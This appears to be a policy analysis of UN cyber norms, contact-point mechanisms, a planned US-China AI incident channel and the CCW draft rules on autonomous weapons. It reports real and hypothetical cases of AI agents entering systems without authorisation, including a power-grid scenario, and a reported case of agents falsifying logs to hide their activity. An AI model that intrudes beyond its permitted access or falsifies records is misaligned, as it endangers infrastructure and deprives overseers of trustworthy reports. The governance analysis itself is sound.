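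China's delegate accused an unnamed state, clearly the United States, of building AI into its strategy for offensive cyber operations and drawing large technology companies into those operations. He also objected to Western countries discussing the abilities of the most advanced models in a small circle. The American delegate replied that threats come from particular countries, and he named Iran. The Russian daily Kommersant reported these exchanges in *Всемирный механизм в действии*. Russia's list of threats left out AI as such but put first the "militarisation of the private sector", meaning technology companies that work for armies and intelligence services.

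Russia and several other states want new rules to be legally binding, while most Western states, led by the United States, want them to stay voluntary. Russia argues that a state can ignore a voluntary norm without legal consequences. Western governments reply that international law already binds everyone in cyberspace and that the problem is compliance, which a new treaty would not improve if nobody could verify it. Binding rules on computer networks are possible at the UN, where the General Assembly adopted a convention against cybercrime, initiated by Russia, in December 2024. But that treaty is about prosecuting criminals and does not require governments to give up any of their own operations. At the July plenary the European Union accused Russia of hostile cyber operations, days after the EU and Britain had imposed sanctions on nine people and four organisations from Russia. The Russian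 delegate called the charges false and fabricated. Western states are unlikely to negotiate a treaty with a government that they believe is breaking existing rules.

The two camps also disagree about who may take part. Hakmeh and Kaspar (2026), in *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules*, report that 92 non-governmental organisations applied and that states blocked 50 of them. Russia objected to 43. A single state can block an organisation without giving a reason, and the organisation cannot formally appeal. Hakmeh and Kaspar have an interest in the matter, since both their organisations were among the 50. Russia says that it excluded groups that had made politicised judgements, and European states turned down some Russian applicants in return. The thematic groups may still hear outside experts, but delegates disagree about how freely. On AI, a forum of governments alone will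 lack much of the evidence, because private companies build the models and hold the records of what an agent did, and security firms are often the first to notice it.

In October 2026 the dispute moved to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. Russia proposed a draft resolution favouring a legally binding treaty centred on national sovereignty. PressAfrik, a Senegalese news site, reports that France called Russia's actions incompatible with the principles it defends at the UN. Ukraine said that Russia was trying to control the Mechanism from outside because it could not do so from inside. Australia supported the critics, and Iran took a milder line. Russia called the accusations baseless and its text neutral in substance.

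Ukraine's remark makes sense given the voting rules. A Russian proposal needs everyone's consent in the Mechanism but only a majority in the Assembly. A month later, the Second Committee adopted Russia's resolution on civilian AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, as CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports. A resolution passed this way would not bind anyone either, and the states most able to carry out cyber operations could vote against it and continue them.

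The thematic groups are due to hold their first meetings from 7 to 11 December 2026. López wrote to delegations about topics at the end of August and sent guiding questions in mid-November. The groups cannot settle anything without the plenary's approval. EU Cyber Direct expects the Mechanism's first cycle to yield modest results, such as a shared view of how the norms apply to ransomware (malicious software that locks data until the victim pays) or a contact directory that works in a crisis.

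### How a confidence-building measure works

In cyberspace, confidence-building measures deal mainly with uncertainty. A state that discovers an intruder seldom knows at once who the intruder is or what they want, and a suspected government that stays silent looks guilty.

The UN directory of contact points, which the second working group launched in May 2024, gives states a way to ask each other about cyber incidents. Each participating state names a diplomatic contact, usually in its foreign ministry, and a technical one, often in its national computer emergency response team. The UN secretariat keeps the list and occasionally sends test messages to see who answers. After an incident, the affected state looks up the other state's contact and sends what it knows, such as the addresses of the computers involved and the times of the activity. The recipient acknowledges the message, makes enquiries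 at home and replies. The sender can then compare the reply with its own records. Governments that agree on little else have been willing to join because neither side has to admit anything or give up any capability.

The contact point directory is one of eight voluntary global measures that states have agreed on, a result the EU praised at the July plenary, according to CADE's *EU outlines priorities for confidence-building measures at UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity*. Most of the others are ways of exchanging views and information. Russia also wants to improve the directory. According to namib.online's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), the Russian delegation stressed two points in July, improving the directory and binding agreements.

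The United States and Russia had set up a more elaborate arrangement in June 2013, with separate channels for three levels of seriousness. Their emergency response teams would exchange technical data on malicious software. Officials would send formal questions about an incident through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, the round-the-clock message offices set up in 1987 so that the two countries could notify each other of missile launches. In a crisis, the White House cybersecurity coordinator and a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council could use a secure telephone line. Technicians could thus handle a virus without causing alarm, and officials could use the secure line to show the other side that a matter had become political.

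On 31 October 2016, eight days before the presidential election, Washington used the channel between the US and Russian nuclear risk reduction centres to warn Moscow against interfering. Hackers whom the United States linked to Russian intelligence had already stolen Democratic Party emails, many of which WikiLeaks and other sites had published. President Obama, who had also warned President Putin in person in September, later said that his officials had seen no further tampering with the election process. The warnings may have helped, or Russia may never have intended to tamper with the voting machines. The channel was meant to clear up misunderstandings, not to stop deliberate acts such as the theft of the emails. In April 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a Russian official said that Washington had closed the two countries' channel on cybersecurity.

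China similarly suspended a military line with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but used it little afterwards (UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*). In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Governments refuse to talk as a form of protest, so a line can be unavailable just when the risk is highest.

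### An intrusion that nobody ordered

Suppose a company in Country A is testing an AI agent on simulated industrial networks. A configuration mistake gives the agent internet access, and it enters the control network of an electricity company in Country B, which has poor relations with A. At two in the morning, with the power still on, engineers in B see an unknown user reading the settings of their circuit breakers.

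The engineers isolate the network and call B's emergency response team, which traces the traffic to rented servers in A. Spying, preparation for sabotage and an accident all look alike at first, because each begins with somebody logging in and looking around. Under the norm on incidents, B's officials should weigh the wider context, the difficulty of attribution and the actual consequences before they decide what has happened. Nobody has lost power, so they have good reason to ask first and wait some hours before responding.

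B's technical contact finds their counterpart in A through the UN directory and sends the server addresses, the times and a request to stop the activity. The contact leaves out how the engineers noticed the intruder, because a real attacker could use that to avoid detection next time. Meanwhile, B's diplomatic contact tells A's foreign ministry that B considers the incident serious and has not yet concluded who is responsible. A's officials have to find the user. The firm that rents out the servers knows its customer, but the officials depend on the firm's goodwill unless A's law lets them demand the name. The customer itself may know nothing, just as OpenAI and Anthropic were at first unaware of the intrusions by their own agents.

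If A identifies the company by eight o'clock and the company shuts the agent down, A can send B an explanation that B can check. B can see whether the activity in its records ended when the company says it stopped the agent, and whether the agent's instructions mention the electricity company or only a fictional target. An agent that got into the grid by mistake has probably also entered places of no military interest, and B can ask those organisations whether it did. A can also hand over the passwords the agent collected and point out any hidden access it left behind. A government preparing sabotage would be reluctant to do this, because it would lose the access it had gained.

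B still cannot be certain, because A could have invented the records or used the company as a front. The records might also be false without anyone in A knowing. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that the agents at Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. B would do better to rely on evidence that the agent could not reach, such as records from the server firm and from B's own network.

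The message to A also has a legal effect. Under the law of state responsibility, a state answers for a private company's conduct only if it instructed, directed or controlled the company. At two in the morning, A is therefore probably not responsible for the intrusion. But if the agent continues after B has told A about it and A does nothing, A is knowingly allowing the use of its territory, contrary to the norms, and B has better grounds to suspect that the apparent accident was deliberate.

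The procedure works only if someone in A answers at night and A can question its companies quickly. It also needs time. If the agent had opened the circuit breakers during a military crisis, B's leaders might have felt they had to respond before A's officials found the right firm. A direct line between leaders would then matter more than the directory, though A's leader could say little more than "we did not order this, and we are looking into it".

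### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, whose companies make the strongest models, are trying to set up a line for this kind of incident. They discussed an official AI dialogue in May 2026, when President Trump met President Xi in Beijing, but did not formalise it until September. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and afterwards announced the dialogue and an "incident line". *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reports that Bessent wanted the two sides to agree on the main dangers, such as uncontrollable agents and non-state hackers. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the first dialogue as part of the two countries' mechanism for economic and trade consultations.

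At the end of Xi's visit to Washington, on 25 and 26 September, both governments published the agreement in nearly the same words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence", while the Chinese text has "AI incidents". Trump told reporters the same day that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and did not want to share its lead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. An incident channel is compatible with that position because it requires the United States neither to slow down nor to share its lead.

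In a November speech quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other of serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. Official statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent planned to discuss the channel, safety protocols and testing standards with He in Shenzhen, but Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) noted that the talks had so far produced few tangible results. China's account of the two presidents' meeting there on 19 November included a pledge of more cooperation on AI, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as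 China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger for notification would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country. Both governments still need domestic rules that require AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also interviewed by VOA, would look for serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold would keep out trivial alerts, but it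 would also exclude the agent in the power grid, which had not yet broken anything. Triolo's would cover that case but might produce too many notices, since automated intrusions are common. A workable rule might require notification of any unauthorised access to a short list of systems, such as power grids, hospitals and nuclear command, and of incidents in other systems only after serious harm.

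Mistrust is the larger obstacle. A government that reports an accident reveals something about what its companies can do and how poorly they control their technology. On 8 September, Washington accused six Chinese firms of malicious campaigns to copy the output of American models, which Beijing denied. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* adds that the private sector has little part in the planned system. But the first notice of an incident will probably come from a company. Triolo thinks the channel could survive periods of tension if both sides protect the sensitive information that passes through it.

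### Have the norms changed conduct?

On 23 December 2015 the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the expert group's report, including the new norms. On the same day hackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers for several hours. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Russia had been a member of the group that wrote the norm on critical infrastructure, so the norm did not restrain it. In 2024 American agencies warned that hackers working for the Chinese state had placed themselves inside US energy, water and transport networks so that they could disrupt them in a conflict. China has denied this. The norm covers damage to infrastructure but not presence in its networks, so such an operation does not clearly break it.

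The norms may still be useful despite these cases. Victims and their allies cite them when they publicly accuse a state or impose sanctions, and a government that has endorsed a norm finds it harder to openly defend breaking it. Nobody can count the attacks that governments considered and dropped. Judging whether a promise changed behaviour requires a pledge by an identifiable state about a specific act, and some record of that act before and after the pledge.

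The closest thing to such a test is the pledge that Obama and Xi made on 25 September 2015. Each promised that his government would not conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to give its companies a competitive advantage. The pledge did not cover spying on each other's governments and armed forces. They also agreed to answer requests for help over malicious cyber activity and to set up a hotline for such cases. The United States had put pressure on China beforehand. In May 2014 prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with stealing from US companies, and in April 2015 Obama created a power to impose sanctions for cyberattacks. In the weeks before the visit, officials signalled that they were preparing to use it against Chinese firms.

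In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that breaches by China-based groups had fallen by about 90 per cent in two years. US intelligence agencies found in early 2018 that Chinese cyber activity continued, but at significantly lower volumes than before the pledge. Other governments sought the same promise, and G20 leaders adopted it in November 2015.

Critics point out that the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so the pledge cannot deserve all the credit. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption at the time, and both efforts may have stopped officers from hacking on the side for private profit. But FireEye saw the steepest fall in the summer of 2015, while the two governments were negotiating under the threat of sanctions. Most plausibly, American pressure worked, and the pledge gave Xi a way to yield without admitting past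 theft.

The figure of 90 per cent probably overstates the fall in intrusions, because any count misses those that nobody noticed, and the hackers may have become harder to detect. China's civilian Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were more careful, took over much of the work from the army. The security company CrowdStrike reported attempts on seven American technology and pharmaceutical companies within about three weeks of the pledge. But the intelligence agencies, which did not depend on what private firms noticed in their customers' networks, also saw a real reduction.

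The critics' strongest argument is that the reduction in Chinese hacking did not last. In November 2018 a senior official of the US National Security Agency said that China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The next month US prosecutors charged two men with stealing from companies around the world on behalf of the Ministry of State Security, and the US government called the theft a breach of the pledge. By then the two countries were in a trade war, and Beijing had less to lose by annoying Washington. Still, a reduction of two or three years is more than can be shown for the UN norms with any single state, and it came from a narrower promise that carried consequences if broken.

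The pledge's wording also had a weakness, because it depends on intent. The pledge allows the theft of a jet engine design for an air force but not for an aircraft manufacturer, and in China the same state-owned group may supply both. AI makes intent harder to judge. The group that Anthropic caught in 2025 targeted both companies and government agencies, and an investigator who sees only that an AI agent copied files has little evidence of whom they were for.

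## What the draft rules on autonomous weapons say

The draft rules on autonomous weapons are longer and more technical than the UN's 11 short norms for cyberspace. They were negotiated in Geneva by a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) under the CCW, whose members argued over single words. From 2024 to 2026 the group had to agree by consensus on "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised the draft between rounds of talks. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has five parts, which define the weapons (diplomats call them lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS), recall existing law, set out prohibitions and measures of control, list precautions before use, and deal with accountability.

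The group adopted its non-binding final report on the night of 4 to 5 September 2026, and UNODA lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. In November the treaty's review conference extended the talks for two years (AP, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, 2026), so the September report remains the most detailed text the group has agreed on.

A loitering munition can be used to test each clause. It is a small unmanned aircraft with a built-in warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target. Suppose a commander wants to get her transport aircraft past enemy air defences. She loads a loitering munition with the radio signatures of two types of enemy air-defence radar and sends it to a ten-by-ten-kilometre square for thirty minutes. If the munition detects a matching signal, it dives on the source. If it finds none in that time, it destroys itself. It has no radio link,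 so she cannot see what it has found or call it back.

### Which weapons the definition covers

The December text defines a LAWS as a system that combines weapons with other technology and can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator taking part in these steps. The munition qualifies because it recognises a radar by its signal, selects it and attacks it. One note in the text says that a system still counts when an operator sets the parameters of its targets, as the commander did. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) defines a target profile as the set of conditions under which a system applies force, and argues that every weapon that finds and strikes its own targets needs one. Exempting weapons whose parameters people had set would therefore have exempted almost all of them. A second note says that a system also counts when it is used only to damage objects, despite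 the word "lethal" in its name.

Delegates had long disputed how wide this definition should be, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes technical debates about it in September 2025. A year later they settled on new wording. Shortly before the adoption on 4 September 2026, in den Bosch put on record how the group understood it. The UN transcript of his statement comes from speech recognition and is not an official record, but his main points are clear. The definition depends on what a system "is capable of", not on its main function or the purpose it was designed for. The group had considered definitions based on purpose and had not adopted them. If the munition had a radio link and a second setting in which it sent back a picture and waited for approval, it would apparently count as a LAWS in both settings, because it could strike unaided.

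The chair also explained the phrase "specific group of targets", which marks a limit of the definition. It refers to targets picked out by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation. If the commander's staff had located the three radars of one battery and sent the munition against them, the attack would seem to fall outside the definition. In the example, the definition covers the attack because she has named two types of radar and left the munition to find one. The attack is harder to classify if the commander knows that a certain battery is somewhere in the square but not where, because her officers have determined the group but the munition has to identify which signals come from it.

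Sari (2026) thinks the definition should depend on how the operator and the system divide the work. People use operational and legal criteria to narrow down the possible targets step by step, so even with a truly autonomous weapon, neither identification nor selection is fully automated. Here the commander has chosen the kind of target, the place and the half-hour, and the munition selects the object. Sari also divides the legal duty to verify a target into gathering information, judging its reliability, classifying the target in law, and picking out the individual object. The commander can do much of the first three in advance, but she has left the last to the munition.

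### Duties for people and a ban on unlawful weapons

The second part of the December text restates international humanitarian law, which imposes duties on "States, parties to armed conflict and individuals, not on machines". Nobody can therefore treat the munition as the offender if it hits the wrong thing. The commander and her state must attack only military targets (distinction), refrain when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain (proportionality), and take care to spare civilians (precaution). The text also repeats the Martens clause, an old provision under which the principles of humanity and the public conscience protect people where no treaty does.

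The third part of the draft prohibits states from using a LAWS that by its nature causes unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate or cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law. It also prohibits them from using one to attack civilians. These bans do not cover the munition if its seeker can reliably tell an air-defence radar from the radar of an airport or a fishing boat.

Another prohibition bears more directly on autonomy, because it covers any LAWS whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. The commander knows the size of the warhead, the square and the time limit, but not where in the square the radar will be. This hardly matters over empty desert. In a town, though, a mobile radar may be next to a clinic, which the munition would not detect. The same weapon can therefore be lawful in one place and unlawful in another.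 The text does not specify how sure the commander must be that the effects can be anticipated and limited.

Diplomats call this structure the two-tier approach, which means banning some systems and regulating the rest. Switzerland judged the draft that the chair circulated on 3 September partly by whether it followed this approach, according to a UN transcript of that day. France's delegate said a week later that the final report confirmed the approach, as recorded in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. The banned tier adds little to the law, since everything in it was already unlawful, but it records that the major military powers accept that autonomy does not excuse breaking the law. A broader ban would have to cover weapons that existing law allows, and Israel and Russia both hold that existing law is enough.

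Under one clause of the December text, states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that nobody could use lawfully, apart from the minimum needed for training and countermeasures. In den Bosch removed the clause on 3 September because some delegations could not accept the word "shall", which sounded like treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already have. He suggested that negotiators might return to the clause. Austria and Brazil regretted its removal. Without it, the bans cover only use, as the Geneva Protocol of 1925 does.

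### Two further rules from the Red Cross

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold the law of war, accepted the July 2026 draft as a basis for a treaty but thought it still lacked two rules. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supplies wording for both.

One draft rule would prohibit states from developing or using LAWS designed or used "to be triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", a phrase that closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which using such weapons would not risk breaking the law, because a machine would have to recognise civilians as well as wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also expects the weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and terrorists.

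The other rule would restrict LAWS to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. Unlike a tank, a civilian bus that becomes a lawful target while carrying troops may no longer be one by the time the weapon strikes.

Both rules would permit the radar munition. Its strike might kill the radar's crew, but it responds to the radar's signal, not to people. The commander could break either rule by changing the signatures. If she loaded the signal of a civilian airport's radar that the enemy air force was borrowing, she would be targeting an object that is military only by use, which the ICRC would forbid even where present law allowed it. If she loaded the signals of soldiers' mobile phones, the profile would represent people, which the other rule would forbid.

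Earlier drafts came close to the rule on objects. The ICRC cites the December text as an example, although its looser wording limits LAWS to "military objects". By July the restriction was gone, and the ICRC asked for it again in the final week. The rule would exclude many common targets, such as a bridge on a supply route or a commandeered lorry, which is probably one reason armies resist it.

### Measures for human judgement and control

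The central requirement of the December text is that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" so that the use and effects of LAWS comply with international law. The text sets out five of the measures states should take to ensure this, and the radar munition meets most of those five quite easily.

| Measure in the text of 18 December 2025 | The radar munition |
|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations, with due regard for ethics | Met if the commander makes the assessment before launch. The text does not fix how thorough it must be. |
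| Effects that the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control, including through limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Two types of radar, thirty minutes, 100 square kilometres and one strike. The text sets no maximum for any of these. |
| No significant change to the mission by the system itself without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning | Met as long as the list of signatures stays fixed in flight. |
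| Timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation | Met by self-destruction after thirty minutes, although nobody can recall the munition. |
| A defined perimeter, and use only against military objects | Met, provided that the seeker does not confuse civilian radars with military ones. |

In the last week delegates disputed almost all of these measures. The UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of one afternoon's debate, records many of their reasons. The chair's latest proposal had dropped the limit on the number of engagements. Denmark welcomed the change, but Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC wanted the limit back. Norway explained that such a limit makes a weapon stop after a certain number of strikes until a human authorises more. The limit matters a great deal for a drone that carries twenty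 small bombs, though not for a munition that can strike only once. China found the limits on scale, duration and area too restrictive and would have kept only the one on target types.

Israel objected to the clause on mission changes, arguing that a system may lawfully adjust itself within limits set in advance, without a person approving each change. The United States also found the clause problematic in practice and in law. Belgium worried instead that someone at the manufacturer might approve a change, and wanted the text to name the system's operator. The American delegate objected to the words "in a timely manner" in the clause on deactivation because humanitarian law sets no general time limits for weapons. He preferred a measure that would apply, where feasible, once a weapon no longer served its military purpose.

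Delegates also disagreed about whether these measures were requirements or examples. Israel, Canada and Australia treated them as options to suit the circumstances. Pakistan did not want states to choose among them, and the ICRC considered all of them necessary for every autonomous weapon, even if the details varied. The United States considered a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit harm to civilians always necessary, but thought the other measures should depend on what was feasible. It also thought one clause too weak because the clause required only that somebody "can" limit a weapon's effects, without requiring them to do so.

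The hardest question was what the commander must be able to do after launch. Ten minutes into the flight, the radar's crew might surrender but leave it switched on, and she might hear of it but be unable to do anything. Norway pointed out that the duty of constant care, in Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol, requires people to reassess an attack when circumstances change. It supported an Irish proposal that humans must remain able to act on their judgement. Singapore replied that air defences may have only seconds to react, so nobody could intervene meaningfully. Finland added that every weapon has a point beyond which nobody can call it off.

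Norway thought the Irish wording required people to be able to make a new judgement whenever the law demands one, but did not require constant supervision. The United States proposed measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement "to the extent feasible". Under the December text, self-destruction alone is enough, so the commander's munition complies. Under Norway's approach, it might also need a radio link, at least for missions on which the situation could change within half an hour.

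### Legal review, testing and bias

The fourth part of the December text covers what states should do before they use a LAWS. They should review whether international law would prohibit the weapon in some or all circumstances, as parties to the first Additional Protocol must already do under its Article 36. The December text described all the measures in this part as "in addition to their legal obligations". Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement by an international alliance of campaign groups, calls for deleting these words because the measures should themselves become obligations. By 4 September the review clause appears to have used "must", judging from Turkey's statement that evening. Turkey, which has not joined the Protocol, accepted the word only to the extent that each state already has such a duty.

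A reviewer might approve the radar munition for open country and forbid its use near towns. Six weeks later, engineers add the signature of a third radar, taken from intercepted signals. The December text would require a new review if the change significantly affected how the weapon identifies targets. After the adoption, the French and American delegates both said the group had not settled how to deal with modified systems. This is a serious gap for weapons that run on software, since an update can change which objects they attack without changing the hardware.

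States should also test their systems, including through realistic simulations, and train the people who use them, so that commanders understand what a weapon can and cannot do. In a later exchange recorded in a UN transcript, a speaker appealed for the word "realistic" to be put back into the draft, arguing that realistic simulations create confidence in a system and inform human judgement. In the example, the munition could perform excellently against the testers' own radars on a test range. Tests with the enemy's decoys, reflections from buildings and a coastguard radar on a similar frequency would reveal more. The draft does not set a pass mark for any of these tests.

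By July 2026 the draft had gained a more demanding clause, which required the functions a weapon uses to identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. The draft also required traceability and explainability. For the munition, this would mean that the commander can foresee which of two matching signals it will pursue and that it chooses consistently. A record of its flight would also have to survive, and someone would have to be able to explain why it classified a signal as a match. Because the munition destroys itself, it would have needed at least a transmitter to preserve that record.

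Two further measures concern bias. States should do what they can to prevent unintended bias in the system, including in its data. If engineers recorded all the radar signatures in one desert, the seeker may perform worse on a humid coast. States should also counter automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output even when they have evidence against it. Suppose planning software proposes the square to the commander, but a scout reports that the radar left it the day before. If she launches anyway because the software is usually right, automation bias has affected the attack before the munition takes off. Automation bias would also weaken any rule that a person must approve every target, since an officer who approves fifty proposals an hour is unlikely to examine each one. The December text recommends reducing both kinds of bias "as much as possible" but gives no way to measure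 them.

### Who answers for a mistake

Under the last part of the December text, people cannot transfer responsibility to machines. States must prevent and suppress violations, have internal procedures to investigate incidents, and ensure that individuals are accountable. They should also provide understandable controls, instructions and training to help people use the weapons properly.

If the munition destroys the weather radar of a civilian airfield, these clauses require the commander's state to find out why. Investigators may learn that an engineer mislabelled a signature, that the testers never tried a weather radar, and that the commander relied on their work. Sri Lanka's delegate warned of this problem in the final week. Criminal liability for war crimes depends on intent and knowledge, and either may be very hard to find in a commander whose software failed. The state remains responsible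 for what its forces do, but there may be nobody to punish. The text requires individual accountability but does not resolve such cases. France listed how to implement accountability in practice among the points that experts still had to work out. On 3 September the chair had shortened one of these clauses so that it would not interfere in states' internal matters.

### What disappeared on the last day

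Delegates finished the report in private on 4 September. According to a Washington Post account summarised by the Indian news agency IANS, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text after the UN had switched off its cameras and observers had left at its request. The Post, which relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks, reported that the two delegations removed the requirement that weapons operate predictably and reliably, the reference to ethical considerations, and a provision that humans review military targets identified by AI before an attack.

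Human Rights Watch (2026) also holds Russia and the United States responsible, among other states. It adds that the final version lost its references to design and development, and to explainability and traceability. On the eve of the adoption, Human Rights Watch was still recommending that the text add the word "human" to both judgement and control. A week later, Austria complained, without naming anyone, that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

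Neither the State Department nor the Russian foreign ministry answered the newspaper's questions, so there is no official explanation for these cuts. The public debate earlier in the week suggests some reasons. The chair acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the terms in the predictability clause as agreed terms of humanitarian law. On ethics, Israel found it confusing that one clause tied the assessment of legal and ethical considerations to a responsible chain of command, and the United Arab Emirates did not want ethical considerations read as new legal duties. Israel also opposed wording that might require a human determination in each use of a weapon, and one would expect a similar objection to the review of targets. On design and development, Turkey and India both wanted to protect legitimate research, but neither publicly asked for this cut. Russia gave none of these reasons,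 and the United States may have had others.

Deleting the references to design and development, together with the earlier loss of the clause on manufacture, matters more than deleting "predictable" and "reliable". A commander cannot correct a badly designed seeker, and the people who could correct it now have less guidance. Neither "predictable" nor "reliable" was in the December text, so deleting them undid a gain from the first half of 2026. In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the final report still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. A weapon too erratic to aim at a military target also remains illegal under the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. But engineers will find it much harder to test whether a seeker's effects "can be understood" than to test its reliability.

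Human Rights Watch also lists as a loss the narrowing from all international law to humanitarian law alone, though this may overstate the change. The chair described the adopted text as referring to "international law applicable in armed conflict", wording the United States had proposed. Norway had said this meant much the same as the older wording, since it would include human rights law as far as that applies in war.

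### Is "control" too vague?

The rest depends heavily on the word "control". Campaigners originally wanted "meaningful human control". Cook's *Taming Killer Robots* calls that standard useless, and potentially harmful, until someone refines what it means in practice, and proposes a test based on time, geography and discernment. The United States went further, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. It argued that "human judgement and control" was a new term that humanitarian law does not contain and that states understood differently, and that experts should spell out existing rules instead. By contrast, several states pressed in March 2026 for binding language requiring judgement and control throughout a weapon's life, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

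Defenders of the concept answer that the context has to decide how much control is needed. Norway argued that the form and extent of control necessarily vary with the situation, and Canada that people must judge each case. A ship's defence against missiles over open sea needs less supervision than a munition hunting radars near a town, and no single figure for time or area would suit both. The December measures also address much of Cook's test, because they refer to duration, area and types of target. Sri Lanka pointed out that armies could invoke context to lower the standard whenever that was convenient. The ICRC, which favours the measures, acknowledges that they set no maximum area or duration. A munition that circled for a week over a whole province could therefore meet the same wording as the commander's.

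The September compromise changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". Israel supported the change because the older phrase suggested continuous human control over a weapon in operation. Pakistan opposed it because "human" no longer applied to "control", so a reader might think a machine could control itself. To address this concern, delegates added that human beings exercise control directly or indirectly. Under this wording, the commander controls the munition indirectly, through the limits she set before launch.

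Turkey and Russia have put on record how they read the text. Turkey accepts it as a technical reference that creates no new obligations and no legal standard beyond humanitarian law. It says the text should not be read as requiring constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use, or as barring autonomous functions within a mission that a human has authorised. Turkey also rejects the idea that the text could become the basis of a binding treaty. Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control is an important means of complying with the law, but that each state should choose its "specific forms and methods". If so, Moscow could decide for itself that thirty minutes, or thirty hours, of unsupervised search leaves a commander in control, and other states could not cite a figure in the text to contradict it.

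## Why the autonomous weapons talks have not produced a treaty

The September 2026 report is not legally binding, so Russia and Turkey could interpret it in their own way. States would need a new protocol to the CCW or a separate treaty to give it legal force. A protocol would add specific prohibitions and restrictions to existing humanitarian law, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). After twelve years of talks, states have not agreed to negotiate one.

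### How the CCW makes decisions

The CCW has five separate protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. A state that joins the convention must accept at least two protocols and may decline the others. Israel, for instance, has not accepted the one on incendiary weapons. A new protocol takes effect six months after 20 states have accepted it, and it binds only the states that accept it.

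Adopting a protocol is much harder than joining one. The parties decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if none of the 128 formally objects. They hold a review conference about every five years, meet annually in between, and leave the detailed work to expert groups, which may do only what their mandates allow. The 2023 mandate asked the group on autonomous weapons to produce only elements of an instrument (United Nations, 2025). According to a UN transcript, in den Bosch described the task as "Nothing less, but also nothing more" when opening the group's last session. By the end of that week, a majority of the CCW's parties favoured negotiations, but the group had no authority to begin them.

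The parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a mandate, an expert group's report or the text of a protocol. It can also stop a meeting from starting, because the parties confirm the rules of procedure and adopt the agenda by consensus.

A state has reason to block a protocol even if it could decline to join, because other governments can use the protocol to judge the weapons of states that stayed out, and parts of it may eventually become customary law, which binds everyone. India, which supports further talks but not a quick treaty, told the UN preparatory meeting in September that states should avoid stigmatising emerging technologies.

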